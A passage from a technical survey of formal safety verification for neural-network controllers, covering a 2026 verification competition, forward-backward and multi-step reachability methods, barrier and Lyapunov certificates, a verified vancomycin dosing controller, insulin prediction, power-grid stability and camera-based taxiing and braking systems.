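CORA and CROWN-Reach obtained all eight results, each in less than half a second. JuliaReach obtained only the four results for the middle response, and immrax reported none. No two tools gave conflicting results.

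A formula from school physics reproduces the whole table. An aircraft that descends at speed v and pulls up with acceleration a loses v²/(2a) feet before it levels off. The closest starting state is 129 feet above the intruder, so the aircraft can lose 29 feet. For a pull-up, the middle response is 7/24 of gravity, or 9.4 feet per second squared, and the worst is a quarter of gravity, or 8.05 feet per second squared. At 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft loses 27 feet with the middle response and 31 with the worst. At 19.5 feet per second it loses at most 24 feet, and at 25.5 it loses at least 35.

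The proofs therefore imply that the networks order the pull-up immediately from every starting state in the range, since with a one-second delay the aircraft would lose at least another 19.5 feet. At 25.5 and 28.5, even the strongest response that the benchmark allows, a third of gravity, would lose too much height from the closest starting state, so the refutations there do not reveal a fault in the networks.

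None of the refuted cases is a collision either, because the aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and the test covers only the first ten. A pilot who comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude during the test still has at least 15 seconds to move away. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examines collision avoidance without a time limit for networks of this kind.

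### The rest of the 2026 competition

Four tools took part. The table shows how long each took on the problems where they differed most clearly. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved | – |
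| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |
| All results: proved / refuted / unknown | 14 / 7 / 2 | 14 / 7 / 1 | 11 / 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 0 |

One of CORA's 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only a starting set with 40% of the required width in each dimension. One of immrax's two refutations is doubtful, because the accompanying text describes it as a proof. immrax also treats every network as acting continuously, although the benchmarks update the network's output at fixed intervals.

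In the docking problem, a network with two layers of 256 neurons steers one spacecraft towards another for 40 seconds. The speed in metres per second must never exceed 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance in metres, so the craft has to slow down as it approaches. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set grew so fast that after 95 seconds of computation it could neither prove nor disprove that the craft obeys the limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit's curved boundary, since every other problem in the competition has flat boundaries.

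The starting set is probably part of the difficulty. The craft may begin 99 metres away at 0.396 metres per second, and the speed limit at that distance is 0.403. An over-approximation that is wrong by 2% at that corner of the starting set overlaps the forbidden region. JuliaReach also failed on the full problem, but succeeded after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198.

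The navigation problem isolates the effect of training. A simple robot must drive around an obstacle and be in a goal area after six seconds. Either of two networks can control it, each with two layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained the first on individual states, as usual. To train the second, they represented each uncertain state as a set, passed the whole set through the network, and adjusted the weights according to the result. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first network and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

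Both networks satisfy the specification, but the robustly trained one magnifies small differences less, which keeps the over-approximations tighter. Training against worst cases had the same benefit for power grids. The benefit is larger in closed loop, because each step would otherwise enlarge the error from the previous one.

Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can check in isolation. Frequent control updates add to the difficulty because each one can introduce more error.

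### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC, published in March 2026, shortens the forward calculation by adding a backward one from the unsafe or goal states. To prove that a system avoids unsafe states for 50 steps, it might compute 47 steps forward from the starting set and 3 steps backward from the unsafe states. The system is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe states and the last one also contains no state from which the system may become unsafe within three steps. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the last forward set must lie wholly inside a set of states from which the system is certain to reach it.

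The backward sets start out very loose because a wider assumed input range gives looser bounds on the network, and at first that range is the entire operating domain. Akinwande and colleagues therefore compute a backward set, use it as the new domain, and repeat. In the running example, with a target of −0.1 to 0.1, a domain of −1 to 1 and linear bounds with α = ½, the first pass restricts x to within ±0.9, the second to within ±0.83 and the third to within ±0.78. The passes settle at ±0.67, still far from the true answer of ±0.2. On a six-variable model of a rotating aircraft, repeated passes shrank the volume of the backward set about 200-fold.

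An over-approximation of the set of states that reach the goal would be unsound. The most successful of the methods tested draws sample states, keeps those that certainly reach the goal in the next step, and fits a box among them. A forward calculation from the whole box must then confirm that every state in it reaches the goal.

The tests used three research models, each with a small, a medium and a large network. One forward-only run checks both arrival and avoidance, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

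| Model | Forward only | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 2–3 s | 10–17 s | 6–9 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 1,158–2,928 s | 261–385 s | 260–409 s |
| Rotating aircraft | 5,823–7,223 s | 7,350–10,659 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

For the car, FABRIC was up to seven times faster on a single question and two to four times faster on both questions together. For the cart, the backward calculation took more time than it saved. For the aircraft, FABRIC was about 1.7 times faster on avoidance but slower on arrival. The split between forward and backward steps was set by hand, and choosing it automatically remains future work.

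### Bounding all the steps together

*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents CLIPPER, a method that addresses the loss of dependencies between time steps. CLIPPER joins all the time steps into one long computation, with a copy of the network and the plant's equations for each step. It bounds the plant's nonlinear terms, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, above and below by linear functions with adjustable slopes, much as CROWN bounds a ReLU. A verifier can then propagate linear bounds from the last state back to the first, through both the network and the plant.

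The method begins with plain boxes at each step and uses these longer chains only where the boxes fail to prove the property. If the bounds are still too loose, it uses branch and bound, which can split on neurons or on the range of a state variable at any time step. When it splits a state variable's range, it computes separate boxes for each half from that step on, which keeps the later approximations tight. In the analysis of a single network, only the input ranges can be split this way. With 96 pieces allowed, splitting ranges at intermediate steps left a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting set alone, and took 15% to 25% more time.

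Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time steps. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four systems that violate their specifications. Counting both kinds of result as solved, CLIPPER solved 10 instances, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach and two older tools based on integer programming four each. On the unicycle problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while the older tools took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

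CORA was faster there, at 13 seconds, and also on both navigation networks, where it took 265 and 7.4 seconds against CLIPPER's 865 and 106. The likely reason is the wrapping effect. These vehicles turn as they drive, which rotates the reachable set. CLIPPER stores each set as an axis-aligned box, which fits a rotated set loosely, and it compensates by splitting more often. CORA uses zonotopes instead. CLIPPER does better with more state variables. It handled a 12-variable aircraft model in 15 seconds and the six-variable attitude problem in 3.5, while CORA settled neither.

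No tool in this comparison solved the quadrotor or docking spacecraft problems. CORA and CROWN-Reach both found proofs for the quadrotor in the 2026 competition, but the competition used continuous motion. Akinwande and colleagues caution that a tool's performance there may not carry over to a version that moves in discrete time steps, because the two versions behave differently. The docking problem remains unsolved in both.

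## Proving safety for unlimited time, with drug dosing as the case

An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes runs for about 26,000 control steps in three months, whereas the cruise control proof covered 50. Following the reachable set for 26,000 steps is rarely practical, because approximation errors compound, and such a proof would still not cover any later step. Proofs for unlimited time use induction instead. This requires finding a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and showing that a single step from anywhere in the set ends inside it. The system then stays in the set, and therefore safe, for however long it runs.

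### Invariant sets, barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A set that the system never leaves is an invariant set. For a closed loop x(k+1) = g(x(k)), the condition on a set S is

g(x) is in S for every x in S.

In the running example, g(x) = 0.5x, so [−1, 1] is invariant. If only deviations of 2 or more are dangerous, a system that starts in [−1, 1] is safe forever. The bounds don't have to be tight. Even the linear bounds of ±0.85 on the next state are enough, since these lie within [−1, 1]. The error cannot build up because the argument starts again from [−1, 1] at every step.

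The hard part is finding the invariant set. Suppose the plant that rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step also shrinks it by 10%. The state settles towards the centre, yet the square with corners at (±1, ±1) is not invariant, because the corner (1, 1) moves to a point on an axis 1.27 from the centre, outside the square. A disc around the centre is invariant. Engineers describe such shapes with a function, taking all states where its value is below some threshold.

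A barrier certificate is a function B that keeps the system's states apart from the unsafe ones. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state three conditions, for constants γ ≤ δ < η:

- B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state;
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ δ, then B(g(x)) ≤ δ.

In the running example, B(x) = |x| satisfies these conditions with γ = δ = 1 and η = 2. For a plant whose state changes continuously, Li and colleagues use a function h that is negative outside the safe set, and require dh/dt ≥ −ah wherever h ≥ 0, for some positive constant a. This limits how fast h can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

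A Lyapunov function V proves that the system also settles. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. In the running example V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so κ is 0.75. After ten steps V is about a millionth of what it was.

The starting states from which a system settles form its region of attraction. Verifiers work on boxes, but a box may not be invariant, as with the rotating plant. Li and colleagues therefore check that, for every x in a box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls as required and the next state is still in the box. If this holds, the part of the box where V is below ρ is invariant and belongs to the region of attraction. For the rotating plant, V can be the squared distance from the centre, with ρ = 1. The corners of the square have V = 2, so they meet the first condition even if the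 next state is outside the box.

The bounding methods used on single networks can check such formulas. The check is difficult close to the target, where V and its change both approach zero and even slightly loose bounds make it fail. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the target from the check. The proof then shows that the system enters this region and stays there.

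### How programs find the function

A common method uses two programs. One proposes a function, and the other searches for a state that violates the conditions. Each violation becomes training data for the next proposal.

For example, suppose a plant has two variables, x and y, which become 0.5x + y and 0.5y at each step, and the first program proposes functions of the form V = x² + cy².

1. It proposes c = 1. The checker finds the state (0, 1), which moves to (1, 0.5), so V rises from 1 to 1.25. For V to fall there, c must be above 4/3.
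2. It proposes c = 1.5. The checker finds (2/3, 1), where V rises from 1.94 to 2.15. This violation requires c to be above 16/9.
3. It proposes c = 2. At each step V now falls by 0.75x² − xy + 0.5y², which is positive everywhere except at the target, so no violation exists.

In practice, V is often a neural network and the checker is a verifier. If the checker only samples states, finding no violation is not a proof. If the checker rejects every proposed V, the system may still be safe, since another form of V might have worked.

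Li and colleagues report that the method often needs a specially chosen first guess and can produce a function that is hard to verify. The alternative is to train directly on the bounds that the verifier computes, much as Giraud and colleagues did for power grids. For a two-dimensional quadrotor model, this produced a controller and function that took a fifth of the time to verify.

### Dividing the proof in two

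A person can sometimes find the invariant by hand, and then the network has to satisfy only a simple condition. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) split the proof in two this way in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. A network verifier shows that the network has some property ψ. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, then confirms that any controller with ψ keeps the system safe.

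Their example is a car in a crosswind. At each step its position p changes by its sideways velocity v plus the wind w. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change in velocity. Property ψ is that, for readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

|network(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25.

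This relies on the invariant that p + v + w stays between −2 and 2. Substituting the network's output into the equations cancels everything in the new p + v + w except the network's deviation, which is below 1.25, and sensor errors of at most 0.75. The next position equals p + v + w plus the change in the wind, so it always stays within 3 of the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, where ψ applies again. Daggitt and colleagues checked the safety proof in four different theorem provers.

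### The vancomycin controller

The antibiotic vancomycin treats severe infections, but the range of safe and effective doses is narrow. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may not stop the infection. *Vancomycert* applies the two-part proof to a neural network that chooses a dose every 12 hours.

The drug model treats the body as one well-mixed volume. A dose D by mouth adds the following concentration after a time t:

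C(D, t) = D k_a / (V_d (k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t)).

Here k_a is the rate of absorption, k_e the rate of elimination and V_d the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration rises until t\* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then falls. The concentrations from successive doses add up.

The network computes the dose from the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons. All the training data came from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a hand-written rule chose each patient's dose twice a day, giving about 2,400 examples.

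The property to check is that the current concentration c plus the peak of the new dose never exceeds the toxic limit C_safe. At the peak the formula simplifies to (D/V_d)e^(−k_e t\*), so the property is

dose ≤ (C_safe − c) V_d e^(k_e t\*).

For a given patient, the right-hand side is a straight-line function of c, so a network verifier can handle it. In an invented example, k_a is 1 per hour, k_e is 0.1 per hour, V_d is 50 litres and the limit is 20 milligrams per litre. The concentration from each dose then peaks after 2.6 hours, and at a concentration of 10 milligrams per litre the network may prescribe at most 646 milligrams.

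The rest of the proof is by induction. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when a dose is due. If doses are at least t\* apart, every earlier dose is past its peak, so the drug already in the blood can only decline. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and the property ensures that the total stays within the limit. The concentration is therefore still within the limit when the next dose is due, and the argument repeats for any number of doses.

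The proof uses three programs. Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network must do, translates a single statement of the property for the other two. The verifier Marabou checks whether the network satisfies the property. The theorem prover Rocq checks the induction for any patient constants that meet the stated conditions, but it accepts Marabou's result as an axiom. A bug in Marabou or in the translation could therefore invalidate the proof without Rocq detecting it.

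Close to the toxic limit, the property requires a dose of exactly zero, but the network always outputs a slightly positive number. *Vancomycert* therefore requires the dose to satisfy the property only up to 99% of the limit. In the last 1%, the dose must be below a small threshold and is treated as zero. A real device would need to withhold these small doses.

### Testing the premises

The proof covers only overdose. A network that always prescribed a negligible amount would pass, but the infection would go untreated. *Vancomycert* did not evaluate how well its network chooses doses, since the aim was to demonstrate the method.

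The property is also simple enough to enforce without verifying the network. One line of ordinary code could reduce any dose above the permitted maximum to that maximum, and the induction would then hold for every network, including a retrained one. Both approaches require knowing the patient's constants and the current concentration.

Those constants can change during treatment. *Vancomycert* cites a study in which 31.7% of patients suffered kidney damage from vancomycin, and damaged kidneys eliminate the drug more slowly. The proof has some margin because it treats the drug already in the blood as if it stayed constant. With the figures above, the 646-milligram dose takes the concentration to about 18, not 20. But if elimination has slowed to a fifth of the assumed rate, the same dose takes it to about 21. Adding up the doses provides no further margin, although *Vancomycert* says it does,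 because the sum is exact in this model. Errors in the constants don't accumulate from dose to dose as long as each decision starts from a fresh, accurate measurement.

The proof assumes that the network receives the exact modelled concentration at the moment of dosing. Hospitals measure concentration from blood samples, which takes time and introduces some error. If a reading is 2 milligrams per litre too low, the concentration can rise by 2 milligrams per litre more than intended, and the margin may not cover the difference.

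A more basic problem with the drug model is that doctors treat severe infections by giving vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. With an infusion, the concentration peaks when the infusion ends, so the formula for the peak would change. The induction should still work, since the concentration still rises once and then falls, but someone would have to redo the proof with a realistic model. *Vancomycert* acknowledges that more accurate models divide the body into several compartments.

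Two smaller gaps are easier to close. The published formula for total concentration counts only the doses the controller gave and omits any drug already in the blood at the start. The argument would still hold with that drug included if its concentration is already falling. The check on the network also covers only temperatures from 36.5 to 40°C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Healthy adults often have counts of 5,000 or 6,000, so a patient who recovers could leave this range. Software could replace any input outside the range with the nearest verified value before it reaches the network.

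### Insulin

Automated insulin delivery is much closer to clinical use, but the proofs cover less of the system. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) lists four commercial systems that already had regulatory approval in the United States or Europe. One of them, Tandem's Control-IQ, used simple linear regression to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusted the insulin accordingly.

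Bagheri and colleagues trained a small neural network for the same kind of prediction. It takes an hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals, and outputs six predictions for the next half hour. The data came from a simulator with 30 virtual patients, but the researchers excluded ten because their simulated glucose became negative. The network's typical error was 3 milligrams per decilitre, far below the 12 they would have accepted.

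They then used a verifier to check whether the predictions were consistent with basic physiology, for example that insulin lowers glucose, meals raise it, and glucose cannot jump by more than 40 in five minutes. Although its average error was low, the network violated every property when inputs ranged over all values in the data. This may be because the simulated patients took much of their insulin with meals, so the data do not clearly separate the effects of the two.

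Some narrower properties did hold. If glucose had been exactly 180 for an hour and the patient then ate a meal of a certain size, the network always predicted more than 200 half an hour later. When the readings could vary between 180 and 183, it no longer always did. A larger network passed that test but failed another that the small one had passed, and one of the proofs for the larger network took 16 days.

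These are open-loop results about a predictor, so they do not show that a pump using it would keep a patient safe for any length of time. The vancomycin argument would not carry over directly, because it relies on the controller always being able to give a zero dose without breaking its one rule. An insulin controller has to avoid both high and low glucose, cannot take back a dose, and has no advance information about meal times.

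Neither network is near clinical use, as both were built for research and trained on simulated patients. The vancomycin controller would first need a realistic drug model, an allowance for measurement error, and evidence that its doses cure infections. The glucose predictor would need to satisfy its required properties over the full range of readings, and the whole control loop would then need a safety proof.

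### Stability of power systems

After a short circuit, the generators on a power grid swing against each other and must synchronise again. Engineers have long used energy functions, a kind of Lyapunov function, to predict whether they will. With the classical formulas, engineers often cannot confirm that a stable case is stable, and a function fitted to one grid becomes invalid when a line or generator is added or removed.

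Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, build an energy function as a sum of small neural networks, one for each of nine types of component or pair of components. The same nine networks work for a grid of any layout. On a 5-bus grid, they certified a larger region of attraction with the learned function than with the classical formula.

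Han and colleagues used a solver to search the full range of states and parameters for violations, but only on small grids, which had 6 to 15 buses in the first round of training. For grids of 50 buses or more, they relied on sampling. In the final test they drew 100 million samples for each of 100 grids with at least 200 buses. They regard the function's validity on medium-sized grids as almost assured, but this is an extrapolation. The samples for a 200-bus grid cover only a tiny fraction of its possible states, because it has at least 200 state variables, and even two values for each give more than 10⁶⁰ combinations.

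Han and colleagues also trained networks to classify whether a microgrid, a small local grid, stays stable after slight disturbances. They checked these networks only by sampling. When a network trained on a 4-bus microgrid classified a 123-bus one as stable, it was right only 7% of the time. A network trained on the 123-bus microgrid made no such errors in the samples from the three microgrids tested, but errors reappeared in 2 of 42 variants with one bus removed. This network identified about 16% of the stable settings of the 123-bus microgrid, compared with under 7% for an older condition derived by mathematical analysis.

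### Exact regions of attraction

Most learned Lyapunov functions certify only part of the region of attraction. An equation due to the mathematician Vladimir Zubov can identify all of it. In the version used in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), V must satisfy

dV/dt = −(1 − V²)φ(x)

along the system's path, where φ is positive except at the target, and V must approach 1 at the edge of the region. The region of attraction is then exactly the set where V is below 1. For example, if dx/dt = −x + x³, the state returns to zero from anywhere between −1 and 1 and from nowhere else. V = x² satisfies the equation, with φ = 2x²/(1 + x²), and equals 1 at exactly those two limits.

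Harting and colleagues point out that training usually enforces such conditions only at a finite number of points, so the result still needs a separate proof. Their network learns a model of the plant from recorded paths, and a final layer adjusts the model's equations so that the condition holds everywhere by construction. This guarantees that the learned model is stable, but the real plant may still behave differently.

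### Monotone systems with thousands of variables

Barrier certificates are easier to check when the system is monotone, meaning that a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later. On a motorway, for instance, more cars now do not lead to fewer cars at the next moment. If the barrier function B also increases with the state, the highest corner of a box of states leads to the highest next state and therefore the highest next value of B. If that value is at most δ, then the next value of B is at most δ from every state in the box, so one simulator run replaces a search through the box.

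Alavi and colleagues prove that when a system is unsafe only above a limit, every safe monotone system has a barrier function of this increasing kind. They trained neural networks with this property built in and certified a traffic model with 1,000 variables in nine minutes. In 13 minutes, they also certified a controller for 13,659 simplified oscillators connected like the buses of a large test grid. Two older methods failed on a population model with only three variables. The oscillators needed only 13,666 samples, which amount to a proof if the system is monotone, unlike the samples in the power-system study.

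The method assumes monotonicity and does not check it. Alavi and colleagues argue that engineers can often infer it from the physics, as with traffic, and name drug delivery as a case where danger means exceeding a limit. However, feedback can destroy monotonicity. The running example is monotone because its next state is 0.5x. With a stronger controller, u = −1.5x, the next state would be −0.3x. The deviation would die away faster, but a larger state would lead to a smaller next state. Such a system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though this adds variables.

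## Networks that take camera images: taxiing, landing and driving

The controllers analysed so far receive a handful of numbers, such as a distance, a speed or a drug concentration. If a network receives a camera image instead, the closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(h(x(t), ξ(t)))).

Here h is the camera, which turns the state x into an image, and ξ stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light, weather and skid marks. The plant f and the network π are available as equations, but h is not. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024), there is no established way to model the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

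Images also contain too many numbers to split into ranges. A colour image of 360 × 200 pixels has 216,000. Verifiers often let each pixel of a given photograph vary slightly, but this does not describe a moving camera. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. Limits wide enough to include that change would be too loose to prove anything.

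Researchers model the camera's geometry, train a network to imitate the camera, or describe only the errors in the network's estimates. Much of this work uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline.

### Modelling the geometry

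In a simple camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100, a runway light 10 metres to the side and 40 metres ahead appears 25 pixels from the centre. If the aircraft could be up to a metre to either side of its assumed position, the light appears between 22.5 and 27.5 pixels from the centre. Calculating such a range for every line and corner converts a set of aircraft positions into a set of images, which a verifier can pass through the network. Santa Cruz and Shoukry applied this approach to landing in *NNLander-VeriF* (2022). The approach suits runways because their markings are few and have known shapes.

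Estornell and colleagues allow several objects to move in different ways. They split the scene into objects, write each object's movement as a function of the state, bound every pixel of each object with linear functions, and overlay the results. They then propagate these bounds through the controller and the plant. The method handled colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels and controllers with six layers on three standard research tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Bounding one set of images at the largest size took 4 to 26 seconds. The reachable sets were useful for several time steps, but were generally looser for larger images.

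*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take over a range of camera positions and angles. The scene is reconstructed from photographs as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. Overlapping blobs are the main difficulty, because simply allowing for every possible front-to-back order can make the upper bound white. The program instead compares blobs in pairs, and it can handle scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

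A geometric guarantee covers every image that the drawing rules can produce from the permitted states, so it covers wet tarmac or a parked aircraft only if the scene includes them.

### A learned generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate images like those from the camera. Their 10,000 training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway, as seen from the wing of a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. They reduced each image to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, the input format of a small research version of TaxiNet.

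The generator turns a position, a heading and two random numbers, called latent variables, into an image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from simulator images, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as simulator images. The latent variables are meant to account for details that position and heading do not determine, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Feeding the generator's output into the controller creates a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The final generator had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, small enough for existing verifiers.

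The steering angle in degrees is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres and θ the estimated heading error in degrees. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded φ in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that it stays on the runway from any position on it, provided that the initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of its direction reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

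This guarantee covers the images that the generator can produce when both latent variables are between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues had trained with a range of −1 to 1, but images near the ends of that range contained artefacts. The proof allows any sequence of such images, so it does not require successive frames to be independent. However, it probably does not cover even the training images, because a generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly.

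Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. This works well for comparing generators, but a short distance does not prove that the controller responds to both images in the same way. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work in which sequences of pixel noise made a network steer the aircraft off the runway.

The combined generator and controller has since become a standard test problem, and Ladner and colleagues include it in the 2026 verification competition. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tightened the closed-loop analysis in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* by joining the plant's equations to the two networks and bounding several time steps at once. In one taxiing test with cells twice as wide and twice as high, the two-step version proved safety at 3 seconds, but the earlier method and a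 one-step version did not.

### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also introduced a driving problem, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis on the same problem. The table divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

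| Image model and analysis | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The complete result in the second row applies to a generator that imitates the camera poorly. The greyscale generator scores 0.449 for structural similarity on images not used in training, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues built an alternative, which they call a world model, whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting. Its greyscale version scores 0.713 with 30,000 parameters, compared with the generator's 430,000. Its colour version has 29,000 parameters and scores 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a generator with 3.86 million.

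Physical latent variables make the guarantee easier to interpret, because it covers a stated range of lighting instead of a range of numbers with no physical meaning. The guarantee also covers lighting that changes from one frame to the next, although real lighting rarely changes that fast.

The colour result relies on a simplified perception network. The benchmark's original network has 1.73 million parameters, and its distance estimates are off by 0.17 metres on average. In a test limited to about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified only 10 cells with this network. It verified 120 cells with a simpler network of 98,000 parameters, but that network's average error was 0.38 metres.

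Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that latent variables without physical meaning harm verification because analysts have to give them wide ranges. Their model has no such variables and produces one greyscale image of 96 × 96 pixels for each state. On a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator. But the guarantee covers only that one image per state, so it no longer holds if the light changes. The model with physical latent variables is a better starting point for a camera used outdoors.

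### Counting the network's errors

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed Boeing's full-size TaxiNet without modelling the camera. The network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. They ran it on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing and counted how often each true position and heading led to each estimate. The table gives their results for heading.

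| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages and a similar table for position replace the camera and network in a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. When the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet estimates the position correctly 84.2% of the time and the heading 67.5% of the time. The model treats the two errors as independent, so in the model both estimates are correct in 57% of steps. In another 4.5%, the errors cancel and the controller still steers straight. In the remaining 39%, it makes an unnecessary turn.

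A program uses such steps to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. A calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because it uses only the tables.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects an image if the activity of certain neurons matches a pattern associated with large errors. About 82% of images passed, and among these the accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. The probability of ten in a row would be about 3 in 100 million if rejections were independent, but a cause such as low sun would probably affect the next image too.

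The guarantee is a probability of failure for images like those in the data set, and it assumes the system draws a new image independently at each step. The percentages are estimates from a finite sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the result, but could do so for at most four steps within two hours.

### Why a run of frames differs from one frame

Suppose that the error in estimated position stays within some bound in 99% of frames. If frames are independent, the probability that it does so in 100 frames in a row is

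0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Almost two runs in three then contain at least one frame outside the bound.

Without independence, the 99% figure for frames does not determine what share of whole runs stay within the bound. That share is 99% if one run in a hundred consists entirely of bad frames and the others have none, but zero if every run contains exactly one bad frame.

Clustered errors affect fewer runs but do more harm in each. If the steering formula above receives a new estimate once a second, a 5-metre position error in a single frame moves the aircraft about 0.6 metres off course before later frames correct it. If every frame has the same error, the aircraft settles where the estimated position is zero, 5 metres from the true centreline. A constant heading error of 10 degrees can add 0.44 × 10/0.74, or about 5.9 metres. Together, these two constant errors would take the aircraft past the edge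 of the runway, 10 metres from the centreline.

Lighting produces such clusters. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The next table shows the probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

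| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for each step | Drawn at random for each step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the earlier method, which pools all images. The accuracies imply that about 57% of the images were dark. If the lighting stayed constant throughout each run, the average risk would therefore be about 33%. The pooled figure is close to this average but does not separate the 3% risk in good light from the 55% risk in the dark. An airport could use that difference to restrict when the system operates, although even a 3% risk over 40 steps is far too high for service.

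Watson and colleagues also give a rule for lighting that changes unpredictably. Suppose that each 20-step stretch has a failure probability of at most ε whenever its starting conditions satisfy a given requirement, and that the aircraft still satisfies that requirement at the end unless it has failed. Then k stretches in any order have a failure probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The model still draws images independently within each stretch, so a dirty lens or a worn centreline could make the true risk higher.

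### A contract for the perception error

A contract requires the perception network to keep its error within a stated bound. A proof then shows that the rest of the control loop is safe for every error within that bound, and separate tests check whether the network stays within it.

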